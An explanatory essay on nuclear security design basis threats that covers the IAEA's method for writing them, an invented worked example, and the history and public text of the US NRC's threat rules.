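# Design basis threat: how nuclear security specifies its attackers, and what happens when an attacker cannot be bounded

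## What a design basis threat is and what it assumes

A design basis threat (DBT) is an official description of the attackers that a nuclear plant's operator must be able to defeat. It specifies their number, skills and weapons, what help they have from people inside the plant, and what they can do to its computers. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian reactors, has had DBTs in its rules since 1979. The Commission's *Design-basis threat (DBT)* defines the term as a description of the "type, composition, and capabilities of an adversary" that a security system has to protect against. The public rules give only a general outline, and the Commission keeps the exact numbers and weapons secret. Most countries with major nuclear activities now have their own DBT, according to Harvard security scholar Matthew Bunn's 2020 MIT lecture, *The danger of nuclear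 terrorism and what can be done about it*.

### What the plant has to protect

A reactor makes heat by splitting atoms in a chain reaction. Its control systems can stop that reaction within seconds, but the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep heating the fuel as they decay. This heating is strong at first and gradually weakens. Unless water keeps carrying the heat away, the fuel can melt.

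That happened at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011. An earthquake cut off all outside electricity to the plant, and the tsunami that followed knocked out most of its remaining power. Outside power took 9 to 11 days to return, according to the US National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety and Security* (2016). Reactors sit inside thick containment structures, but the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014) concluded from the accident that containment cannot hold back every release once cooling has been out for several hours or longer. Used ("spent") fuel also needs cooling, and it sits in pools of water outside the containment. A plant's security measures therefore protect the controls on the chain reaction, the cooling systems and the spent fuel.

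Radiological sabotage is the crime that the guards are there to prevent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Radiological sabotage* entry covers any deliberate act against a plant, or a component of it, that could "directly or indirectly" endanger the public by exposure to radiation. The word "indirectly" matters. Someone who never goes near the reactor but disables its cooling commits radiological sabotage. Someone who wrecks equipment to cost the company money does not, provided that no radiation could reach the public as a result. (A separate US DBT deals with the theft of material for nuclear weapons. Most power reactors run on fuel that nobody could readily use in a bomb, so sabotage is their main concern.)

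Plants have backups for most important equipment, so the loss of a single machine will rarely harm the fuel. Security planners therefore think in terms of target sets, which are combinations of equipment or operator actions whose loss together could damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. If a plant had two cooling pumps, each able to provide all the cooling needed, the pumps would be a target set only as a pair, and the defenders would succeed if they saved either one.

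The list of things worth guarding depends partly on how planners describe the attackers. *Glossary of Security Terms for Nuclear Power Reactors* (Roundtree and Chalk, 2017) calls a piece of a target set "achievable" when it lies within the capabilities included in the DBT. *Technology-inclusive requirements for physical protection of licensed activities at commercial nuclear plants*, an optional set of rules in the Code of Federal Regulations for newer kinds of reactor, uses the same word. An operator that chooses these rules must identify its achievable target sets, and the rules also cover operators that can show they have none.

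### An idea from accident engineering

The term "design basis" comes from safety engineering. Nobody can build a plant to survive everything, so engineers specify a set of events, such as an earthquake of a given strength or the break of a given pipe, and show that the plant's essential functions would survive them. Anything worse is "beyond design basis". As the National Academies explain, the US regulator applies this idea to both accidents and attacks. Its design-basis accident is a specified set of failures that the safety systems must cope with, and its design basis threat (DBT) is a specified set of attacker attributes that the security systems must cope with.

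The design basis accident and the DBT both exist to guide design, and neither is a forecast or a list of everything that can go wrong. Operators have other ways of dealing with worse accidents, such as extra layers of protection, training, and portable pumps and generators. A beyond-design-basis threat is an attacker stronger than the DBT. The National Academies found in 2016 that the US industry routinely assessed the risk of accidents beyond the design basis but had no equivalent process for attackers.

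### Who does what, and why there is a line

A state's intelligence services, police, armed forces and nuclear regulator first pool what they know about who might attack a nuclear plant, and with what motives and abilities, in a threat assessment. One of these authorities, often the regulator, derives the DBT from it. In the United States, the commissioners who head the regulator settle the details, using their staff's analysis of intelligence. The operator (in US rules, the licensee) then works out what the attackers described in the DBT could attempt at its site, designs a defence and submits a security plan, which the regulator evaluates.

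This division of labour follows *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, a 2021 guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The guide does not bind states, but many base their national rules on the agency's security series. Under the guide, operators should also contribute what they know about local threats and, if the regulator asks, tell it how a proposed DBT would affect costs, operations and safety.

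Security planners need a limit on the attackers they must prepare for, because a larger group, or one with better tools and more time, could defeat any defense they design. Suppose a regulator tells a planner to expect six people with hand tools and no inside help (the numbers are invented). She can then work out how long each barrier will hold them, how many guards must reach which door and how soon, and what this will cost, and the regulator can check her answer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Threat Assessment* page describes the purpose in much the same way, as finding out "how much physical protection is enough".

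The line also divides responsibility between the operator and the state. The IAEA asks each state to set a level of adversary capability above which the main responsibility passes to the state, because a company may lack the means to resist a stronger attacker. Accordingly, Roundtree and Chalk define the primary job of a plant's armed responders as dealing with threats up to and including the DBT. The operator may still have to help against a stronger attacker, but it does not have to be able to defeat one alone.

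A state can specify the security measures an operator must have, such as the number of guards and the type of fence, without giving the operator a DBT or any other information about the attackers it has in mind. The IAEA calls this the prescriptive approach and suggests it for sites where an attack would do less harm. Where the harm could be severe, it recommends a DBT, which lets each plant fit the defence to its own layout and gives the regulator a standard for judging that defence. But a DBT requires more expertise from both the regulator and the operator.

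The choice has financial consequences. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed in June 2026, would move physical security away from prescribed measures and towards performance-based criteria. The commission estimates that the full package, which also changes drug testing and spent fuel storage, would produce net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, replies in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the rule would let owners dramatically weaken their protection to save money. Whether a cheaper defence is good enough depends on which attackers it must stop, so the fewer measures the regulator prescribes, the more protection depends on how the DBT defines those attackers.

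### The bounded-adversary assumption

Showing on paper that a defense would beat an attacker is useful only if the result also applies to the attackers who might really come. This depends on what can be called the bounded-adversary assumption, which is that someone can state an upper limit on the attacker in advance and that the limit will hold until the next review. The name and the three conditions below, which together make up the assumption, are an analysis of the method and not the regulators' wording.

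1. An upper limit on the attacker exists, and the people who write the DBT can know it.
2. A defence that beats the stated attacker also beats every weaker or different one.
3. The limit holds until the next review.

Earthquakes come fairly close to meeting all of them. Geologists can study a fault's past and estimate the strongest shaking it is likely to produce. A building that stands through strong shaking will usually stand through weaker shaking, and the fault will be much the same next year. The estimates can still be badly wrong, but an earthquake would expose a mistake in the design only by chance. Bunn's lecture contrasts earthquakes with terrorists, who will try to pick out the site least able to withstand an attack, watch the defences and bring enough force to defeat them, and plan for the main and backup systems to fail together.

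A planned attack undermines the way engineers calculate the chance of a double failure. If each of two pumps has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when the plant needs it, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. An attacker who targets both pumps makes the second failure depend on the first. If someone who has disabled one pump has an even chance of disabling the other, the chance of losing both becomes 1/100 × 1/2, or 1 in 200, which is fifty times higher. Even the first 1 in 100 is doubtful here, since it came from records of wear and breakdown, not from evidence about attackers. Accidents can break independence too, as the tsunami at Fukushima did. Engineers who find that kind of shared weakness can move the backup power above the flood line, but an attacker can respond to a fix by looking for another way in.

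The first condition, that a limit exists and can be known, is partly a question of policy as well as fact. The IAEA expects caution to raise the attacker's assumed abilities and cost to lower them, and it tells states to weigh cost and the effect on operations when they decide where the operator's main responsibility ends. The result is a limit on the operator's duty, and attackers may well exist above it. The National Academies state that the DBT is not designed to be the worst case. The condition can still hold as long as attackers above the limit are very unlikely or the state can stop them.

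Threats that nobody has seen yet are harder to plan for. The IAEA warns that a security system designed only for known threats might fail against future ones, because intelligence has gaps and threats change. It therefore asks states to consider abilities that no attacker has demonstrated, provided they are credible. But judging whether an undemonstrated ability is credible requires some idea of the adversary's limits. For a group of armed people, there is a good deal of evidence about those limits, from military experience to the weapons on the market.

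The second condition is the easiest to overlook. A defence that stops one attacker should also stop another who is weaker in every respect, with fewer people, poorer weapons, less knowledge and less time. But it may not stop an attacker who is weaker in some respects and stronger in others. Suppose there are four locked doors between a plant's fence and the equipment that matters. Each door takes three minutes to force, and the guards arrive seven minutes after the attackers start on their first door. Ten well-armed attackers who know only the general layout try to get through all four doors. They need twelve minutes, so the guards catch them at the third. Three attackers with worse weapons know a route with only two doors. They need six minutes, so they reach the equipment before the guards arrive.

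Attackers differ in numbers, weapons, knowledge, access and patience. One attacker counts as stronger than another here only if it ranks at least as high on all five. A defence that beats the stated attacker gives good grounds for confidence against any attacker that ranks equal or lower on each, but not against one that ranks lower on four and higher on the fifth.

DBTs account for this by assuming that attackers have knowledge of the plant and inside help as well as weapons. The IAEA advises against simply combining the most extreme attributes of different adversaries, and asks for a combination that one adversary could realistically have. This is sensible, since an attacker with every extreme attribute would be very expensive to defend against and might not resemble any real one. However, a real attacker could still exceed the description in a single attribute.

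A related difficulty is that attackers who are weaker in every respect need not attempt a weaker version of the same attack. The National Academies point out that people who could not hope to defeat the guards might avoid them and attack the outside services that a plant depends on. This is only partial evidence against the second condition, because such attackers might want disruption or panic rather than a release of radiation, and because in the United States an operator's ordinary industrial security, not the DBT, is meant to deal with them.

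The third condition is about time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews the threat every 12 months, and the IAEA suggests a review every 12 to 18 months, or sooner if something important changes. Threats can change faster than that. Bunn notes that a January 2014 threat assessment did not mention the Islamic State, which had seized much of Iraq and Syria by June. He asks how a regulator can keep up with such changes and still offer operators some stability, but does not answer the question.

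The IAEA recommends preparing for sudden changes by agreeing on alert levels in advance, each with extra measures that operators can put in place at once. Guards can start working longer shifts within days, but walls and control systems take much longer to change. The IAEA also says that a state may choose to design a new plant against stronger attackers than its current threat assessment indicates, to reduce the possible cost of upgrades once the plant is running. The third condition depends on such a margin, which has to cover whatever attackers gain before the next review and while the operator builds what that review requires. If attackers' abilities grow in jumps, as those of a new armed group or an AI system may, nobody can say beforehand how large the margin has to be.

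## How a threat description is written

When officials set the limits in a design basis threat (DBT), they also decide how much margin to leave for attackers nobody has met yet. The method the IAEA teaches for doing this is rooted in US practice. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, based the original DBT workshop on the practice of the US Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, according to *International Standard for Design Basis Threat (DBT)*, a paper on the agency's training. The IAEA wanted an international version to offer all its members. Specialists from seven countries helped prepare its *Development, Use and Maintenance of the Design Basis Threat* (2009), which the agency's 2021 guide has since replaced. Regulators still train people in the subject. In March 2026, Indonesia's nuclear regulator, BAPETEN, held a workshop on threat assessments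 and DBTs with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (BAPETEN, 2026).

Kristof Horvath, head of the IAEA's Nuclear Material Security Unit, has said that without such guidance, a state's operators may provide too little protection or protection that is irrelevant to the threat.

### The national threat assessment

The IAEA wants customs and computer security centres to work on the threat assessment with the intelligence services, police and armed forces. It tells them all to combine several sources and to look at attacks on other critical infrastructure, which helps a country whose nuclear sites have never been attacked.

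A regulator needs the intelligence services and the police to write a threat description. *Pilot Approach to Develop a DBT-like Threat Statement from Open Source Data* (Ek, 2016) outlines a substitute that uses public data on terrorist and criminal events.

When analysts then decide what to believe, the IAEA asks them to consider a source's technical expertise as well as its trustworthiness, since an honest informant may misunderstand what he has seen. They must also judge how the attackers' attributes might change, so forecasting is part of the first stage, before anyone decides which threats to include.

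For each threat, the IAEA lists twenty attributes that the assessment should cover at a minimum. They fall roughly into four groups:

- What the attackers want and how badly: their motivation, intentions, persistence and dedication, which includes their willingness to die.
- What they have: people, weapons, explosives, tools, transport and money.
- What they can do: their tactics, planning, practical skills and computer skills, and the abilities they have already demonstrated.
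- How close they can get: their knowledge of the target, likely means of access (physical or by computer), influence over operations or staff, chances of exploiting insiders, and local support.

The agency accepts that data may be missing for some of these. An empty entry for computer skills may therefore mean either that a group has none or that nobody has found out whether it does.

### Three groups in an invented country

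Trainers often teach the method with made-up places. The IAEA's workshops use a hypothetical nuclear facility, and the training document *Springfield Processing Plant (SPP) Facility Information* sets its plant in a "Republic of Isotopia". The example here, Tarvonia, is also made up, as are all its numbers. Tarvonia has one nuclear power plant, on a river, and its threat assessment describes three groups.

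The Highland Front is an armed separatist movement that attacks police posts. Its largest known attack involved eight people with semi-automatic rifles and a small amount of explosives. Its members have killed people, but they have always planned an escape. The Front has threatened the country's power supply and has no known computer skills.

The Lantern ring is a criminal gang that breaks into company networks and demands money. It writes some of its own software and once bribed a maintenance contractor. Based on one informant's account, police believe it has four members. It has never shown interest in the nuclear plant.

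River Watch is a protest group of about thirty people who have twice climbed the plant's outer fence to hang banners. They carry hand tools but no weapons.

### From three groups to one description

The IAEA divides the writing of a DBT into five tasks: screening the threats, collating their attributes, adjusting them for policy, tailoring them to the facility and finalizing the result.

To screen potential attackers, officials first identify the targets whose sabotage could have unacceptable radiological consequences. They then ask whether each group could cause such consequences and whether it might want to. The state defines "unacceptable", so a policy decision affects which groups pass the screening.

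The officials exclude River Watch because it has neither the equipment nor the knowledge to do that kind of damage. Under the IAEA's rules, they must record why they excluded it and reconsider if relevant new information arrives. They would have to do so, for instance, if an engineer from the plant joined the group.

The plant's security manager wants to drop the Highland Front too, arguing that his guards could easily stop eight people with rifles. The IAEA forbids this argument. If the officials accepted it, the DBT would contain no armed attackers. The operator could then remove the guards, since nothing in the DBT would require them, and the Front would face an undefended plant. The officials must therefore judge the group as if the existing defences were not there. The 2009 guide had the same rule, and the IAEA expected officials to drop only the least capable threats at this step.

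The Lantern ring is harder to assess because, although police know it can break into office networks, nobody knows whether it could interfere with a reactor's control systems. It also seems to have no motive to release radiation, which would not earn it a ransom. The IAEA allows officials to exclude a group that has neither sufficient motive nor intention, but it urges caution when the group is highly capable. Officials should ask whether the group's apparent motive is consistent with the harm in question, and whether their information is reliable enough.

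Here the information comes mostly from one informant, and criminals who work for money might work for a client with other aims. The officials keep the ring in. Another team could reasonably have excluded it, because neither team has facts that would settle the matter. The rule favours inclusion because wrongly excluding an attacker could leave the plant unprepared, which is worse than wasting money on unneeded defences. But the same reasoning could justify keeping almost any skilled group, so officials still have to decide when a suspicion is too weak to include.

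The officials now collate the remaining groups by sorting them into types. The IAEA allows labels such as "terrorists" or "criminals" for convenience but wants each type defined by its attributes. Tarvonia uses two types, armed and unarmed.

The IAEA's rule against combining extremes keeps the officials from giving a single attacker the Front's rifles, the ring's programmers and the bribed contractor. The rule applies partly because some attributes of different groups may be incompatible, as the IAEA noted in 2009. Tarvonia's police have found no contact between the Front and the ring, so the officials give the armed type only commercial software that anyone can buy. The DBT now depends on a judgement about which alliances are credible, and that judgement could prove wrong if the Front hires the ring next year.

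**Adjusting for policy.** Until now the officials have mostly been interpreting evidence. In the third task they may change the attributes on purpose.

Caution usually raises the capabilities attributed to attackers. The IAEA mentions allowing for uncertainty in the data, keeping defences effective as the threat evolves, and including attributes about which there is little or no intelligence. Public confidence and the concerns of neighbouring states may also raise them. The officials increase the number of armed attackers from eight to twelve because a larger attack seems possible. They also assume that a security guard gives the attackers information, though the Front has no known helper at the plant.

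Officials may reduce the assumed threat because of cost. The IAEA suggests weighing the plant's benefit to society against the harm from a successful attack and the cost of preventing it. It also suggests comparing the plant's protection with that of other things that could do similar harm, such as dangerous chemicals. Suppose the operator reports that defeating twelve attackers would require a second guard station. After some argument, the officials might settle on ten attackers.

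Nobody has ever seen the Front attack with ten people. The figure of ten is a compromise between a cautious estimate and a budget, which the method allows. The IAEA stated in 2009 that a DBT is derived from intelligence but is not intended as a statement about actual, prevailing threats.

The same guide included a warning that the 2021 edition does not repeat. The IAEA wrote that concern about cost should not lead officials to understate the threat, although it may affect whether the state or the operator has to counter it. Tarvonia follows this principle if its threat assessment still puts the Front's strength at twelve attackers and the police or army plan for the two left out of the DBT. It breaks the principle if someone lowers the assessment to ten. The DBT given to the operator lists ten either way, so the operator cannot tell which happened.

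**Tailoring.** The fourth task is to fit the description to the site. The IAEA asks officials to consider the site's location, accessibility, design and operations, and any local threats. Tarvonia's plant stands on a river and has no railway, so the officials add water to the armed attackers' possible routes and leave out rail. An outside company services the plant's computers, so they assume that the ring could recruit one of that company's employees. Including the river was a judgment by the officials, because the Front has never used a boat.

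**Finalizing.** Other authorities and affected parties then comment. In Tarvonia, the police say ten is too few and the energy ministry says it is too many. The IAEA gives no formula for resolving such disputes and leaves the final decision to the authority the state has put in charge. In Tarvonia this is the regulator, which keeps the number at ten.

### The filled-in form

The IAEA's guide ends with a model DBT, a blank form with one column for armed attackers and one for unarmed. Two of its 21 rows cover the attackers' aims (theft and sabotage), five cover general attributes, eight physical ones and six computer-related ones. The form offers choices for most entries, such as "low or high" for funding.

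The table below shows Tarvonia's version, with a last column that is not part of the IAEA's form. In that column, "Record" means the officials copied what they knew about a group, and "Judgement" means they had to decide at least one entry themselves.

| Attribute | Armed | Unarmed | What set the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | No | No | Judgement: a separate DBT covers theft |
| Sabotage | Yes | Yes | Judgement: the ring's intentions are unknown |
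| Number | 10 | 4 | Judgement: largest known attack was 8; one informant for the 4 |
| Funding | Low | High | Record |
| Insider support | Passive, non-violent | Active, non-violent | Judgement for the Front |
| Tactics | Stealth and force | Stealth | Record |
| Planning skills | Knows the site layout | Knows the site layout | Judgement: follows from the assumed insiders |
| Willing to kill | Yes | No | Record |
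| Willing to die | No | No | Record |
| Pathway | Road and water | Road | Judgement: the Front has never used boats |
| Weapons | Semi-automatic weapons | Not applicable | Record |
| Explosives | What one person can carry | Not applicable | Record |
| Tools | Hand and power tools | Tools available on site | Judgement: power tools are easy to buy |
| Technical skills | None of those on the form | Operating plant equipment | Judgement: a recruited contractor might have them |
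| Contributing insider (physical) | Security guard | Maintenance technician | Judgement: the Front has no known helper |
| Software tools | Standard | Malware and own tools | Judgement for the Front |
| Computer expertise | Using commercial tools | New software, process control | Judgement: the ring has only attacked office networks |
| Hardware tools | Mobile phone | Computers and routers | Record |
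| Influence on suppliers | No | Yes | Judgement: one bribed contractor is the only evidence |
| Persistence | Repeated attacks | Long term | Record |
| Contributing insider (computer) | None | Employee of an outside vendor | Judgement: based on who services the plant |

Thirteen of the 21 rows contain at least one entry based on judgement. The other eight also involve judgement, though less visibly, because past attacks show only the least a group can do, while a DBT has to state the most that the operator must prepare for. For example, no member of the Front has chosen to die in an attack so far. Writing "No" in the row on willingness to die assumes that this will also be true of the next attack.

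The form has no row for motive, although motive helped decide which attackers it includes. The omission makes sense for a designer, who needs to know what the attackers can bring and do. But a planner who reads only the form cannot tell that the ring was included based on a guess about whom it might work for.

The computer-related rows set a looser limit than the physical ones. If the form lists 10 attackers, an operator knows that an eleventh is outside the DBT. The entry "own developed tools", however, covers anything from a crude program written in an afternoon to one that took experts years. The IAEA offers the form only as an example, and a state can add detail, but its officials would need some way to measure such tools before they could set a maximum.

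### The looser alternative

Suppose Tarvonia's hospitals also keep strong radioactive sources for treating cancer. The regulator might not want to write a DBT for each one. It could instead use what the IAEA calls a representative threat statement, a more general description of attackers for when the regulator prescribes the security measures itself.

The statement comes from the same national threat assessment but takes four tasks instead of five, because nobody tailors it to a particular site. Each task is usually done less rigorously and may involve fewer organizations. The bigger difference is that the regulator works out the attack scenarios instead of the operator, then turns them into rules, which might cover locks and alarms. This is cheaper, but if the regulator misjudges the attackers, the mistake affects every hospital.

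The IAEA suggests considering a DBT even for a lower-risk site when a known group intends to attack, when a highly capable group has unknown intentions, or when the threat assessment rests on too little data or on unreliable sources. In the last case, the more careful process of developing a DBT can bring in more people who might have the missing facts and make officials explain how they dealt with the gap.

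### What the 2021 guide added

In its 2009 guide, the IAEA described three phases: screening the threats, turning them into a representative set of attributes, and modifying that set for policy reasons. A state could already have separate DBTs for different types of facility, but tailoring was not its own step. The older guide called the looser description an "alternative threat statement" and included no blank form.

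The list of attributes has grown from fifteen to twenty, adding persistence, demonstrated abilities, planning skills, likely means of access, and influence over operations or staff. The IAEA has expanded the 2009 list's single short entry for "cyber" skills to include knowledge of control systems and computer security measures, and has added six rows on computer attacks to the new form. The IAEA also asks states to consider attacks that combine computer and physical means, tampering with equipment before delivery, and attacks from a distance, such as with drones.

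These changes fill gaps, since a state following the 2009 list could have treated computer skills as one of fifteen items. But the changes mostly give officials more questions to answer. A longer list makes an ability harder to overlook, though officials must still decide how much of that ability to assume attackers have.

The IAEA had left the timing of reviews entirely to each state, and the 2021 guide gives 12 to 18 months only as an example.

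### Keeping the description current

A review repeats the process from the threat assessment onwards and may leave the threat description unchanged. The IAEA lists events that could justify an early review, including a change in the law on who must respond and an attack anywhere in the world, even on a non-nuclear target, that changes how serious the threat looks. A new type of facility could also justify one, and an operator can propose a review.

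Some threats require a response before the next DBT review. Attackers' computer skills, for example, can change several times within one review cycle. Or suppose that fifteen members of the Front attack an army barracks two months after the regulator approves a DBT that specifies ten attackers. While officials revise the DBT, the IAEA expects the authorities and the operator to take any urgent measures separately from that revision. Tarvonia could therefore send soldiers to the plant that evening, but the operator's permanent defences would remain designed for ten attackers until the revision and building work were finished.

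The IAEA's warning that systems designed only for known threats may fail against future ones applies here too. Tarvonia's officials have already used the agency's remedies, which are allowing for credible but undemonstrated attacker abilities, adding a margin for caution and holding regular reviews. The first two require the officials to imagine attacks that have not happened. They thought of boats and a disloyal guard. Another team might have thought of drones, and neither team could prove that its choice was better.

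In 2024, the IAEA's member states decided to revise the broader 2011 recommendations that the DBT guide supports, and technical experts began meeting in early 2025. Case Lackner (2025), in *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13*, argues that nobody can predict which technologies will matter most for physical protection in five to ten years, yet the new text has to last at least ten. She therefore advises keeping the text broad, naming specific threats only where unavoidable, and putting the details in lower-level guides that the agency can update more often.

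The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit, draws on her paper but wants firmer requirements. NTI's *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026) criticizes the 2011 text for not stressing continuous threat monitoring. It also proposes that the IAEA's guides set a minimum threat for every nuclear power plant. That minimum would include a well-placed insider, a modest group of well-trained and well-armed outsiders working in more than one team, cooperation between the two, and evolving threats such as computer attacks and drones.

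Tarvonia's DBT would not meet that minimum. It includes no drones, and its armed attackers come as a single team. A common minimum would take those two choices away from the officials and make it harder for a state to save money by assuming weaker attackers. But NTI's minimum also includes "plausible but not yet demonstrated capabilities and tactics", and someone in each country would still have to decide what is plausible.

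## Where regulators draw the line against armed attackers

10 CFR 73.1, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulation, outlines the US DBT publicly. Its current description of outside attackers dates from March 2007. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the notice that introduced this description, contains the old and new wording and the commission's replies to 919 public comments. The exact limits are secret, so these replies are one of the few places where the commission has had to explain publicly why it drew the line where it did.

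### What the public can read

The regulation requires operators to defend against violent assault, attack by stealth, and deception, including diversions. It also lists insider help and, since 2007, cyber attacks. The table compares the old and new descriptions of outside attackers.

| Attribute | Before the 2007 rule | Since the 2007 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Size and grouping | "Several persons" | No size; one group, several groups, individuals, or a mixture, through one or more entry points |
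| Training and commitment | Military training; dedicated | The same, and willing to kill or be killed |
| Knowledge of the plant | Not mentioned | Enough to identify the equipment or locations they need |
| Weapons | Up to and including hand-held automatic weapons | Including hand-held automatic weapons |
| Carried equipment | Explosives and incapacitating agents | The same |
| Transport | A four-wheel-drive land vehicle | Land and water vehicles |
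| Vehicle bomb | A four-wheel-drive land vehicle | A land or water vehicle, possibly combined with an assault |

Most of these changes make the attackers stronger, but two of them also remove a limit from public view. "Up to and including" automatic weapons set a ceiling, so operators knew that heavier weapons were excluded. Without "up to and", automatic weapons are only an example. The NRC also deleted "several persons", which it considered too subjective to be useful, and did not replace it with a number, so the public can no longer tell from the rule even roughly how many attackers it covers.

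The missing limits are in the NRC's adversary characteristics documents, which cover details such as specific weapons and ammunition, and in a restricted guide to meeting the sabotage DBT. These documents contain classified information or Safeguards Information, a legal category for sensitive but unclassified security details. The commission maintains that they are only guidance and that the public text contains every legal requirement. It can therefore revise them after a threat review without a new rulemaking, as long as the revisions stay within the scope of the text. That scope is broad because the text sets no maximum for people or weapons.

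Few commenters liked this arrangement. Some members of the public called it secret rulemaking. Industry commenters wanted the rule to incorporate the restricted documents by reference, so that operators would have a formal say in any change. The NRC refused, partly because incorporation might have forced it to publish them. It said the public could argue about numbers of attackers and amounts of explosive without seeing the secret figures. That is true, but someone who argues for twenty attackers cannot know whether the NRC already requires operators to defend against more.

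The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, saw the drafts, as did the states of New Jersey and Illinois. The NRC says that they had clearance and a need to know, and that it neither received nor considered private comments on the rule. Keeping the number secret makes sense, because an attacker who learned that a plant could stop ten people would bring more than ten. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the number is high enough.

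The commission changed the wording on groups in response to a different complaint. It had first proposed attackers who could operate "as one or more teams". Commenters cited a 2005 decision about the Catawba plant in South Carolina, in which an NRC licensing board had found this kind of phrase ambiguous. An operator could read "or" as a choice and prepare for only one team. The final text requires operators to defend against each of the listed arrangements.

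Suppose there are ten attackers (an invented number). A plan that keeps most guards near the main gate might stop all ten there but fail against two groups of five at opposite fences. A plan that spreads the guards evenly might have the reverse problem. The NRC accepts neither plan. Because its description covers several different attackers of the same size, it helps with the second condition of the bounded-adversary assumption, that a defence against the stated attacker must also work against different ones.

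Every US power reactor has the same design basis threat (DBT). One commenter asked for a separate DBT for each site, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission replied that local differences belong in a plant's security plan. For example, the DBT for a desert plant includes attackers with boats, but the plant's security plan can explain why they are not relevant there.

### How the line moved

US regulators first drew the line according to who the attacker was. In 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, adopted 10 CFR 50.13 amid fears that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida. The rule exempts companies from having to design their plants against attacks by an enemy of the United States, whether a government or another person. An opponent of two planned reactors at Turkey Point, south of Miami, challenged the policy in *Siegel v. AEC* (1968) and lost. The federal appeals court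 in Washington held that Congress had not meant to require power companies to protect their plants against enemy attack.

The words "other person" later caused a dispute, because they could describe a terrorist. Several commenters on the 2007 rule asked why Al-Qaeda did not count as an enemy of the United States, a status that would have relieved operators of any duty to stop it. The NRC answered that the 1967 rule was mainly about attacks that only a foreign military could typically carry out. The DBT defines what attackers can do and, the NRC said, does not focus on their identity, sponsors or nationality. Operators are therefore responsible for stopping ten people with the listed weapons, whoever sent them. The commission also rejected industry commenters' argument that any increase in the DBT would conflict with the 1967 rule.

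With the first DBTs in 1979, regulators began drawing the line by what attackers could do instead of who they were. The commission says it has assumed since then that attackers would be ready to die, although the text described them only as "dedicated" until 2007.

In February 1993 an intruder drove through a gate at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and crashed into its turbine building. Less than three weeks later, terrorists exploded a van bomb under the World Trade Center in New York. In 1994 the NRC added vehicle bombs to the sabotage DBT, but only those carried in four-wheel-drive land vehicles.

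After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC reviewed the threat again, and on 29 April 2003 it ordered operators to meet a stronger DBT. It had consulted federal, state and local agencies and the industry, but had not held the public consultation that a new regulation requires. Operators had to revise their security plans, and the orders led to larger guard forces, more patrols and barriers, vehicle checks farther from the plant, and stricter screening of staff. The NRC did not rewrite the public regulation until four years later. It then told existing operators that they would not need to change their approved plans, because the new text reflected what the orders already required.

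In July 2004 the Committee to Bridge the Gap, an advocacy group, filed a petition for rulemaking (PRM-73-12) that asked for a DBT covering attackers as capable as those of September 2001, with a margin of safety. The group also wanted plants to build "beamhenges", shields of steel beams and cables, to protect against aircraft. The NRC granted the petition in part, because its own proposal already contained several of the stronger attributes the group had asked for. It refused to add aircraft to the DBT or to require the shields, although about 820 comments on the rule supported shields or something like them.

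In the Energy Policy Act of August 2005, Congress told the NRC to revise the DBTs and to consider twelve factors in doing so. These included large coordinated teams, help from several employees, suicide attacks, attacks from the water and the air, large explosives, and attackers with sophisticated knowledge of how a plant works. Some commenters believed the act required the NRC to put all of these into the rule, but the NRC pointed out that the act only told it to "consider" them. The commission added provisions on multiple groups, suicide attacks, insiders, boats and computers, and left out aircraft.

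The most disputed question about ground attacks was how many attackers the DBT should include. Some commenters wanted nineteen, as many as took part in the September 2001 attacks, and others wanted up to two dozen. The NRC replied that even official sources differed on how to count the 2001 attacks. The government's annual terrorism report had described "four separate but coordinated aircraft hijackings", while the FBI had described one act by four teams.

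The NRC based the size of the attacking force partly on a statistical analysis of hundreds of terrorist attacks, including the few very large ones, so whether September 2001 counts as one attack or four affects the result. In a much smaller hypothetical record with nine other attacks, each by six people, counting September 2001 as one attack gives an average of 7.3 people (73/10) and a maximum of nineteen. Counting it as four attacks by four or five people each lowers the average to about 5.6 (73/13) and the maximum to six, so the record no longer contains an exceptionally large attack.

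The commission says it took both views into account but doesn't say how. It also studied terrorists' training manuals and the few known attacks on protected facilities. Past attacks alone cannot determine how strong an attacker the DBT should include, so regulators still have to choose between the average attack, the largest one, and something in between.

### What a private guard force can be expected to stop

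The NRC says the DBT represents the largest adversary against which "private security forces can reasonably be expected to defend". Because this criterion refers to guards, it raises the question of whether the DBT reflects what attackers can do or what guards can stop.

It helps to separate two limits. Let T be the strongest attacker that the evidence about threats supports, and let G be the strongest attacker that private guards can reasonably be expected to defeat. The commission says that it relies on threat assessments and also on the legal limits that guards face. The simplest reading is that the DBT is whichever of T and G is smaller:

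DBT = min(T, G)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that T is 10 attackers and G is 14. The DBT is then 10, which reflects the expected attack. If T is 14 and G is 10, the DBT is still 10, but it reflects what the guards can handle, and the state has to deal with the other four attackers. Both T and G are secret, so a member of the public who learned that the DBT was 10 could not tell which case applied.

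Real attackers differ in more than number, and for some attributes the public record shows what the line depends on. The NRC says it added boats because of intelligence and its contacts with law enforcement, so their inclusion depends on T. It left aircraft out because stopping one takes military weapons, though it insisted that it was not discounting the threat, so their exclusion depends on G. The commission also wrote that private forces might obtain better means of response in the future and that it might then be reasonable to increase the DBT, which would move the line without any change in the attackers.

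The limit on defenders' weapons is fairly objective because the law reserves the most powerful ones for the military and the police. The NRC argues that it would be unreasonable to set a DBT that guards could defeat only with weapons they are not allowed to have. This limit can change, since the 2005 act allowed the commission to authorize more sophisticated weapons for guards.

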